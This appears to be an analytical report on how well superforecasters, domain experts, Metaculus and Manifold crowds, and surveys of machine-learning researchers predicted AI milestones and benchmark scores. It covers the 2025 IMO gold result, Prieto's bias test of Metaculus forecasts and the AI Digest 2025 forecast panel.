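The experts' lead on AI questions does not hold across all the resolved questions. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that seems to count each forecast date separately. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

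Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

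Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, which counts against the idea that they shared a general pessimism about new technology. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may expect more progress in their own field than generalists do, whatever the field, and the AI specialists happened to work in one that sped up. The AI experts may instead have known something the generalists didn't, and a handful of climate questions can't rule that out. But their better AI scores are weaker evidence of insight than they would be if the climate experts had also beaten the generalists.

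Most individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicts no change from today's value and one that extends the recent trend. Both did well because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. On MATH, the no-change algorithm would have been very inaccurate, predicting 50.3% for 2024 from Minerva's score. The overall scores therefore mostly measure how well people forecast when little changes. The near-tie between the groups is weak evidence of which is better at forecasting a fast-changing field.

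Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than being a superforecaster or an expert did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

The organisers hoped to use these scores to judge whose views on catastrophe deserve more trust. They sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. According to a passage from the original tournament report, quoted by a commenter under the announcement, the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising degree on the 45 shorter-run questions. That makes the result less surprising, because outcomes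 in 2024 cannot distinguish between people who expected the same things. The questions for 2030 may separate them better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists by then, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

### Gold at the olympiad

The fourth AI question in the 2025 evaluation asked what year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen on that date or earlier, and the AI experts 8.6%.

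Before the XPT began, two well-known figures in the rationalist world had estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the olympiad. In November 2021, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, were arguing about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. They looked for a prediction on which they disagreed and settled on the olympiad. Under the terms in Christiano's (2022) *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an AI built before the contest would have to be able to win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said it was at least 16%.

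Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky did much research for his forecast. On *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question page on the play-money market Manifold, Christiano explained that he had started below 4% and moved up after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. He had realised that a machine would have four attempts, that solving four of the six problems is enough for gold in some years, and that problems that are hard for people are not always hard for machines. He kept a 4% forecast for the stricter event of an AI solving the hardest problem. He thought a silver or bronze medal would be unsurprising and gave it about 20%. Yudkowsky spent less time on his forecast and did not revise it. Christiano invited him to state a higher number if he wanted more credit, got no answer, and treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

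Christiano and Yudkowsky would settle the bet in "epistemic credit", which Christiano measured in bits. Whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome would earn one bit for each factor of two between their probabilities. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. The asymmetry is fair because both thought gold was unlikely, so a year without it would do little to favor one forecast over the other.

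Christiano also said in advance that if he lost, he would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and treat the result as evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. He didn't think it would show much about extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had received little money.

The comments under his post show how far opinion varied within one community. One reader gave 30% because they suspected the problem would be easier than most people thought. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano admitted that this possibility made him uneasy, but guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him. A former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest of similar style, argued that software could already handle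 most olympiad geometry, which would often be worth 14 points. If a machine also solved the easiest combinatorics problem and one more in algebra or number theory, they said, it would be close to gold. They thought that in a year like 2015, a dedicated program might score 35 points and still be nowhere near solving the hardest problem.

In 2025 two AI systems scored 35 points, leaving one problem unsolved. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes both as experimental language models rather than the specialised solvers that readers in 2022 had in mind.

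### How the market moved

A reader created the Manifold question as soon as Christiano published the bet. One early trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40% and thought the trade was a bargain on the merits, but worried about locking up play money for almost four years. The early prices are therefore poor evidence of what a crowd believed, because one person's bet could move them by 18 points and traders who thought the price was wrong had little reason to wait until 2025 for a small profit.

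Later news mostly favoured Yudkowsky. By April 2024, a system that combined several automated methods had solved 27 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, more than the average gold medallist's 25.9. Around the time of Google's silver-medal result that July, the market stood at 69%.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) noted that no AI had reached the gold standard. The best general-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems from the 2025 USAMO, a similar American contest. After OpenAI announced its result, the Manifold price rose to 93%. Some readers doubted at first whether the announcement met the terms, but the market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

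After GPT-4 came out, a LessWrong member bet $500 that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2026 (*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*). The terms resembled those of a Metaculus question, except that Metaculus also required the AI to be open source, which makes its forecasts hard to compare with the others. Google and OpenAI used unpublished experimental models, so a Metaculus user could have been right to forecast a later date even while expecting a gold medal in 2025.

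### Yes-or-no events

The olympiad forecasts look like more evidence that everyone was too slow about AI.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 | Error in points | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | +97.7 | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% | +92 | 3.6 |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 8.6% | +91.4 | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16% | +84 | 2.6 |
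| Manifold market | about July 2024 | 69% | +31 | 0.5 |

Every error in the table is positive because these were yes-or-no questions about events that happened. The outcome then counts as 100%, and the directional error is 100 minus the forecast, which is positive for anyone who was less than certain. Even a forecast of 95% would appear as "too slow", by 5 points. If an event doesn't happen, the outcome counts as zero, and everyone who gave it any chance is "too fast". Two forecasters can miss on opposite sides of a test score, as Steinhardt and Hypermind did on MATH in 2023, but not on opposite sides of a yes-or-no outcome. The fact that several groups missed in the same direction therefore doesn't show whether they share a bias.

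Only the sizes of the errors are informative, and how different they look depends on the scoring rule. The last column uses log₂(1/p), where p is the probability given to the event, so the difference between any two rows is the credit Christiano's rule would award. The superforecasters' forecast is 1.9 bits worse than the AI experts', because the experts gave the event almost four times the probability. Hypermind's kind of scoring resembles a squared penalty, under which the same two forecasts get 0.95 and 0.84 and look about equally bad.

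The probabilities also need to be compared with care because the forecasts are not of exactly the same thing. Christiano and Yudkowsky wrote down their numbers before Minerva, while the XPT groups could still revise theirs four months after it. The superforecasters therefore had more information than Christiano, and they gave the event less than a third of his probability. The AI experts, many of them with effective altruist ties, gave almost exactly the same probability as he did. But one of Christiano's readers gave 30% to his 8%, which is as large a ratio as the one between the two XPT groups, so a forecaster's group would not have told you much about their forecast on this question.

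One surprising event is also not enough to show that an 8% forecast was wrong, since about one in twelve such events should happen. Epoch AI argued that the 2025 result revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. That fits Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem rather well. The result was also close, since both systems' 35 points were just enough for gold. With one point fewer each, they would have won silver, and the sign of every error in the table would have flipped. The superforecasters would have been 2.3 points too fast, and the Manifold market would have had the largest error, at 69 points.

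## Many Metaculus questions scored together

The XPT's resolved benchmark questions covered only three tests, and the olympiad adds a single yes-or-no event. A Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 offers far more questions. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists a $50,000 prize pool and dates of December 2020 to May 2023. Forecasters made predictions between six months and more than six years ahead. The questions with the longest horizons resolved after Metaculus had judged the tournament and paid its prizes, so the ordinary prize money could not depend on their outcomes.

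*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared forecasts with outcomes for the 69 of the 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Of these, 32 were about the best score on a benchmark by a given date, and 17 were about how many papers researchers would post in some field of machine learning. Another 10 were about computing power, such as the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and 10 were about the economy, such as Alphabet's market value. Prieto warned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted his results.

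### How the bias test works

For each question, Prieto used the Metaculus prediction as it stood when the question closed. Its formula gives more weight to people with good records, then makes the combined forecast more extreme to correct for common human biases.

He found each result's outcome percentile and reversed it for measures where a lower number means faster progress, so that a percentile above 50 always means progress was faster than the median forecast. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text, so better models have lower perplexity. On WikiText-103, a test that uses text from Wikipedia, the median forecast for January 2022 was 15.71 and the best result was 14.80, at the 12th percentile, which becomes the 88th when reversed.

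If the forecasts are calibrated, the results should spread evenly over the percentiles, with a tenth of them below the 10th, a quarter below the 25th and so on. Prieto checked this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of results that fell below some percentile and the share that should have, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The test can detect medians that are too low, which push the results towards the top of the range, and intervals that are too narrow, which push them towards both ends.

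It can also hide two errors that offset each other. Suppose a crowd answers ten questions about test scores and ten about numbers of papers, and the outcomes fall at these percentiles of its forecasts.

| Questions | Outcome percentiles |
|---|---|
| Test scores | 52, 57, 62, 67, 72, 77, 82, 87, 92, 97 |
| Numbers of papers | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33, 38, 43, 48 |

Every test score came out above the crowd's median forecast, and every paper count came out below it. If the crowd were calibrated, ten independent results would all land above the median only about once in a thousand times. The crowd still looks unbiased when the questions are pooled, because the two errors offset each other. Exactly two results then fall in each tenth of the range, and the largest gap is three percentage points.

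### What the categories showed

The results for the 69 real questions were similar. When the questions were pooled, the test did not reject an even spread. The averages for each category are below. An unbiased crowd should average about 50.

| Category | Resolved questions | Average outcome percentile | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 52 to 74 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 | 8 to 40 |
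| Papers | 17 | 23 | 13 to 32 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 21 to 54 |
| All | 69 | 44 | 36 to 51 |

The crowd expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, and faster progress on computing power and papers. Its forecasts for economic indicators also leaned too fast, but that interval includes 50, so this could be due to chance. Prieto found that the benchmarks differed significantly from computing power and papers, and perhaps from the economic indicators too.

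The benchmark result is less secure than it looks in the table, since its interval only just excludes 50. The 32 questions covered only 13 tests and indexes, most of which appeared two or three times with different dates, and related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. An interval that accounted for this would be wider and might well include 50. But three benchmark questions got a percentile of 0 because nobody beat the existing record, which was also about the lowest value the question allowed. Without those three, the average rises to 69. The lean towards "too slow" is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

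The Metaculus crowd's error was also of a different sort from Hypermind's 37.6-point error on MATH. One question asked for the best score in June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. The crowd's median was 57.36, and it put half its probability between 57.32 and 57.61, effectively predicting that nobody would improve on the current record. A new paper then raised the record to 58.70. The crowd missed by only 1.3 points, less than Hypermind's unremarkable error of 2.3 points on video recognition, but its forecast was so narrow that the result fell at the 97th percentile. Prieto suspected the same cause on a question about image segmentation, where the crowd had drifted towards the current record as months passed without a new result.

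The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecaster whose median is the current record can hardly overestimate progress. Many of the tournament's benchmark misses look like this, and they reflect when laboratories publish more than a failure to foresee what AI could do. But Prieto did not think the biggest surprises were near misses in which a paper far exceeded the old record just before the deadline.

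The errors on computing power have a more ordinary explanation. The two worst were on how much speed a buyer would get per dollar from the best graphics card. The result for January 2022 was about a third of the median forecast because card prices had soared. In a discussion of his post, Prieto attributed this to supply disruption after COVID and demand from cryptocurrency miners, both temporary. Any crowd forecasting in early 2021 would probably have missed this common shock. But dropping the two questions raises the category's average only from 24 to 30. The crowd also overestimated the computing power used in the largest AI training run, on both dates it forecast. Those questions have more to do with AI than most of the category, such as the questions on the top-500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

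The crowd seems to have assumed that the number of papers would keep growing exponentially, but growth slowed. Forecasters expected about 9,600 papers on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, and researchers posted about 8,100, which was at the 2nd percentile of the crowd's forecast. Prieto doubted that we can learn much about AI from such counts, since over six months they may depend more on the timing of conferences than on underlying growth.

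Prieto was wary of reading the whole pattern as AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lagged behind. This was partly because of these doubts about the other categories, and partly because most of the forecasts came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The benchmarks were mostly image recognition tests and older language tests, and did not include MATH or MMLU.

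### Accuracy

The crowd's overall accuracy was modest. Prieto used a logarithmic score that compared the probability a forecast gave the actual result with the probability given by an even spread over the range the question allowed. Each factor of two was worth one point, as in Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky. The average score was 0.70, so the forecasts typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times the probability that the even spread did. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. The average score for all of Metaculus' resolved questions with numerical answers was 2.17.

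Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, objected to both comparisons. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice scores better than an even spread across the totals in only two throws out of three, because the even spread gives the rare totals a higher probability. So 70% is compatible with excellent forecasting. The site-wide average is also a harsh standard because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which he said is unusual on Metaculus. Prieto accepted that this could be an important caveat, but within the tournament he found no sign that forecasts did worse over longer horizons or better with more forecasters.

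Forecasters did better on an earlier batch of questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, with an average score of 1.77 on the numerical ones. This group was a mixture of top Metaculus users and AI-safety experts. Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction, but only 34 of the questions had resolved, 11 of them numerical, and he considered that too few to divide by category. This batch could therefore also contain offsetting errors like those in the later tournament.

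### Analyses that pointed elsewhere

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, wrote the analysis that found weak signs that forecasts were too fast, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021). He used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that late forecasts made when the answer was nearly obvious would not make the crowd look more accurate.

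Most of Dillon's evidence came from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. Scoring many questions together can reveal a bias that a single question can't. If forecasts are calibrated, their probabilities add up to the expected number of events, so ten events at 30% each should produce about three. The probabilities on these 41 questions added up to about 17.5 events, and 11 happened. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time. He cautioned that the questions were not independent, since one burst or lull in AI research affects many of them, so the true chance was higher.

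On his other questions, the crowd showed no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate the speed of progress. Progress was faster than forecast on eight of the 16 numerical questions and slower on the other eight. Only two results landed in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have, so the crowd was far too confident. Six of the seven resolved questions about dates resolved early, but a long-range question could only have resolved by 2021 if the event happened soon, so that count is almost no evidence of bias.

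Dillon's result and Prieto's can both be right. The yes-or-no questions ran for a median of 77 days, and many were about whether something new would happen in that time. Forecasters may overestimate the chance of a particular development within weeks and underestimate the next record on an established test. Dillon noticed that some tasks had progressed less than expected, apparently because nobody had tried them, which would make a forecast too fast regardless of the state of the technology.

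In May 2023 Metaculus published its own analysis of all 152 resolved AI questions. On yes-or-no questions, the community's median forecast had an average squared error of 0.207, against 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. On numerical questions, a similar measure gave 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the possible answers. The site's analysts had an interest in a good result, but these figures show that the community did better than uninformed guessing. They don't show whether it overestimated or underestimated AI progress, because a 70% forecast for an advance that doesn't happen has the same squared error as a 30% forecast for one that does.

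In the analysis, the weighted Metaculus prediction beat the plain community median on yes-or-no questions (0.182 against 0.207) but did slightly worse on numerical ones. One of the analysts explained that the community had been overconfident on the worst of those numerical questions, and that the formula had added to the overconfidence by making forecasts more extreme. Prieto scored the weighted version, so some of the extreme percentiles in his data may come from the formula rather than from the forecasters. On at least one language-modelling question, the weighted forecast had a very narrow peak while the plain one was more spread out.

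### After 2023

Mühlbacher asked Prieto whether the benchmark bias was a statistical accident or would last. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but expected that forecasters had already become more bullish. The Metaculus crowd's slight overestimate on MATH for June 2023 fits that expectation, although its MMLU forecast was still too low. In August 2023 Metaculus opened a question about whether the underestimate would continue. It is unclear how it resolved.

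Nobody seems to have repeated Prieto's test on Metaculus's later AI questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus has recently compared the accuracy of AI forecasting bots with that of its best human forecasters, but that is a different test. The newer evidence on the direction of errors comes from other groups of forecasters, such as the panel in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, whose median forecasts for AI research benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results.

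### One forecast from a mixed crowd

Between about 25 and 100 people forecast each question in the tournament, and they could belong to any of the three groups or none. Prieto scored the single forecast that Metaculus made by combining their answers. Tests of that combined forecast can't show whether the forecasters made the same errors. If an average forecast is ten points too low, for example, everyone may have been ten points too low, or half may have been right and the other half twenty points too low.

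In a single tournament, Metaculus forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how fast the number of papers and computing power would grow, so a shared general optimism or pessimism about AI cannot have caused all the errors.

The earlier batch doesn't help compare groups. AI-safety experts took part, but they answered different questions from the later crowd, and their forecasts were combined with other people's. The parallel run on Hypermind is more useful because a second crowd answered the same questions there, but Prieto's audit covers only the Metaculus forecasts.

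## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The XPT had only 32 AI experts, and Metaculus pools its experts with everyone else. Far more researchers have answered surveys. AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, surveyed researchers who had published machine-learning papers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same over the first three rounds. The results of the fourth did not come out until September 2026. A separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), put similar questions to researchers in 2019. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, is unrelated to the similarly named Metaculus tournament.

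| Survey | Authors invited | Answers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 | 2061 |
| Sept–Oct 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 524, of which 296 usable | 2060 |
| June–Aug 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | Six leading venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Six leading venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 usable | 2042 |

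NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML are two of the field's main conferences. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues used a lower threshold of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Nobody can score the respondents' forecasts of when machines will reach these levels yet, but the respondents also forecast dates for dozens of narrower milestones, and some of those dates have passed.

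The samples are large, but most of the invited researchers did not respond. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 20% in 2019. It was 10% in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compared the 2016 respondents with a sample of non-respondents. The two groups differed little in origin, but the non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. The 2024 organisers think their sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Those researchers see results before the public does, so having too few of them could make the survey's forecast dates too late.

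### Two ways of asking

The organisers asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The two formats should produce consistent answers, since someone who gives a 50% chance at 20 years in one should do the same in the other.

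Respondents' forecasts depended on the form of the question. In 2023, those asked for years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave both forms equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

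Forecasts differed even more when the organisers asked about jobs instead of tasks. The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116. In December 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they noted that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

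The calculations add further uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must use judgement both in fitting a curve through each respondent's three points and in combining the curves. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year, while Zhang and colleagues later took the medians of the curves' parameters. Researchers expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2049 under the first method and by 2059 under the second. For outperforming professional testers on all Atari games, the dates are early 2025 and late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 reached that milestone in March 2020, so the forecast was about five years late by the first method and nearly fourteen by the second. Both methods put the milestone too late, and that is a safer conclusion than the size of the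 error.

### Milestones against events

The organisers called a milestone feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to try. No one set rules for judging the outcomes, so the questions were never formally resolved. The dates below come from the 2016 survey and use Grace and colleagues' method.

| Milestone | Median date | What happened | Error |
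|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Start of 2020 | Pluribus beat top players, July 2019 | Slightly too slow |
| All Atari games | Early 2025 | Agent57, March 2020 | Too slow |
| Write simple Python programs | Mid-2024 | ChatGPT could do this in late 2022 | Too slow |
| High-school history essay | Start of 2026 | Probably feasible by 2023 | Too slow |
| Answer easily looked-up questions better than an expert | Mid-2023 | No clear date | Unclear |
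| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | About 2050 | Perfect olympiad score in 2026 | Much too slow |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Not reached by June 2022 | Too fast |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II | Mid-2022 | Not reached by June 2022 | Probably too fast |

The entries for language tasks need some interpretation. In June 2022 Zhang and colleagues thought that history essays and easily looked-up questions might already be within reach, but they knew of nobody who had tested the latest models on those exact tasks. The essay had to earn high grades and pass a plagiarism detector. Passing the detector is easier because chatbots compose new text, and when the grades became good enough is a matter of opinion. The milestone for looked-up questions is strict, since the system has to beat an expert on the topic who also has internet access. The chatbots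 of 2023 still made up facts, so the researchers' date may have been about right.

The code milestone is a clearer case. It required a readable program for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given a description of the task and a few examples. By August 2023, a year before the median forecast date, GPT-4 was doing the harder job of writing and running its own code to solve MATH problems.

The 2016 survey had no milestone for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The closest was for the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates whose problems also have known solutions. The median forecast for that milestone was about 2050, close to the 2047 that Lifland gave for olympiad gold before he saw Minerva's results. If a perfect score at the 2026 olympiad is a fair stand-in for the Putnam milestone, the researchers' forecast was about 24 years too late. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues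 found that the Putnam date had moved 29.3 years earlier since 2016, even though their question was harder to satisfy because it required someone to achieve the milestone publicly.

### Milestones that researchers expected too early

A list like this makes researchers seem to have underestimated AI progress more than they did, because a long-range forecast can only be scored by now if the event happened earlier than forecast. Dillon's questions about dates have the same problem. The 2016 respondents dated 12 of their 32 milestones more than ten years ahead.

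A fairer method, which Dillon used on yes-or-no questions, compares the expected number of events with the number that happened. Zhang and colleagues did this for 1 January 2022. The 2016 respondents expected 3.92 milestones by then and saw two, poker and Atari. The 2019 respondents, who answered after the poker result, expected 1.65 and saw one. Both groups expected slightly faster progress than occurred, although the differences were well within chance. The method counts a milestone only if someone publicly reached it, so it excluded language milestones that may already have been feasible. This is a harder test than the one the 2016 respondents had in mind.

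Angry Birds is the clearest case of a forecast that was too early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach this milestone before any other. In the game, players launch birds from a catapult to knock down towers of blocks, and an annual contest sets AI systems against people. Zhang and colleagues raised the possibility that the large laboratories had not tried, since academic teams with less computing power had won most years. The contest's organisers suspected instead that deep learning was badly suited to the task. On StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server in 2019 but did not beat the best players.

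Robotics also seems to have progressed more slowly than expected. The 2016 respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by the start of 2022. In October 2023, researchers still counted this among the tasks likely to become feasible within ten years. The journal version of the 2023 survey paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), compares forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and finds that 15 dates had moved later and three earlier. Many researchers evidently thought the 2016 forecasts were too early. They may have been wrong about some tasks, because the organisers kept every question whether or not AI had already done the task.

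That finding seems to conflict with the 2019 survey, in which the forecast dates for 13 of 18 milestones were earlier than in 2016. The two teams combined the answers differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Either way, researchers did not steadily move their dates earlier as AI improved. Zhang and colleagues also questioned 49 of the 2016 respondents again. The group's forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few respondents, the shift can't be distinguished from chance.

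### A famous open problem

In 2023 the organisers asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a median of about 2054 in the December 2024 survey. Researchers had moved this date later but moved their date for high-level machine intelligence five years earlier, to 2042.

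In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The claim is still unconfirmed, and on 24 October Todd wrote that nobody had formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years. It would therefore be wrong to count the milestone as a settled miss of 28 years. OpenAI also claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems. If mathematicians confirm enough of those solutions, the milestone might be met without Navier–Stokes, because the survey gives a Millennium problem only as an example.

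Even if the proof holds, the error may be smaller than it looks in years. Survey respondents spread their probability widely. In 2023 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so an arrival 20 years before the median would still fall inside their 90% interval. They were probably similarly uncertain about a famous theorem. Experts also disagreed sharply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 LEAP panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

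### Steinhardt on the typical researcher

After the first Hypermind results in 2022, Steinhardt argued that the typical machine-learning researcher had been even more wrong than the paid forecasters. AI had improved faster than the forecasters expected, they had expected faster progress than he did, and he thought he expected somewhat faster progress than the median researcher.

Only the first step is based on recorded forecasts. The last is an impression from conversations with colleagues, and the surveys can't confirm it because none of their milestones was a score on MATH or MMLU. The best written evidence for it is the MATH team's view in 2021 that reaching 40% by making models larger was impractical, though that is the view of a handful of specialists. The Putnam date also suggests this, but researchers had largely abandoned that date by 2019.

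In 2023 Steinhardt reversed his ranking of experts and generalists, after experts who had registered formal forecasts for a small reward beat the generalists. But these experts were different people from the colleagues he had in mind in 2022. Researchers who never write down a forecast could still be as far off as he had thought, even though those who registered forecasts did well.

### Quick answers and paid forecasts

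The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes and covered the risks of AI and the causes of progress as well as the milestones. Respondents received a reward for finishing it, whatever they answered, and had to decide for themselves what "feasible" meant. Hypermind paid its forecasters small amounts based on their accuracy. They could revise their forecasts and knew exactly which number would count as the outcome.

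The large effect of wording suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and produced one on the spot. Although the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, each estimated dates for only four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. In the 2016 survey, some milestones received as few as 24.

An advantage of the surveys over the contests is that they include people who would never join a forecasting site, because the organisers invited every author at a set of conferences. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. That gap is wider than the one between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on the date of advanced AI, so an error by "the experts" depends a good deal on which experts answered.

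Forecasters who were paid for accuracy also made a large error on MATH, so quick, unpaid answers cannot fully explain the researchers' errors on mathematics. For games and robots, researchers sometimes predicted milestones too early. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how early respondents dated the milestones and how early they expected human-level machine intelligence.

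## Panels that forecast the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Since late 2024, organisers have mostly asked forecasters about tests that were still hard for the best systems, such as fixing real software or solving research-level mathematics. Most respondents to the AI Digest survey expected very capable AI within a few years. On the LEAP panel, experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions.

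### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Respondents could skip any question.

AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed that winter gave it an even chance by 2042. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents also saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These views are common in AI-safety circles, so the respondents are closer to the rationalist-linked forecasters than to either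 of the other groups.

They forecast the best score on five tests. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The figures here cover Tiers 1 to 3, which exclude the hardest problems.

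OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised three of the starting scores.

| Test | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Result | Directional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
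| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |

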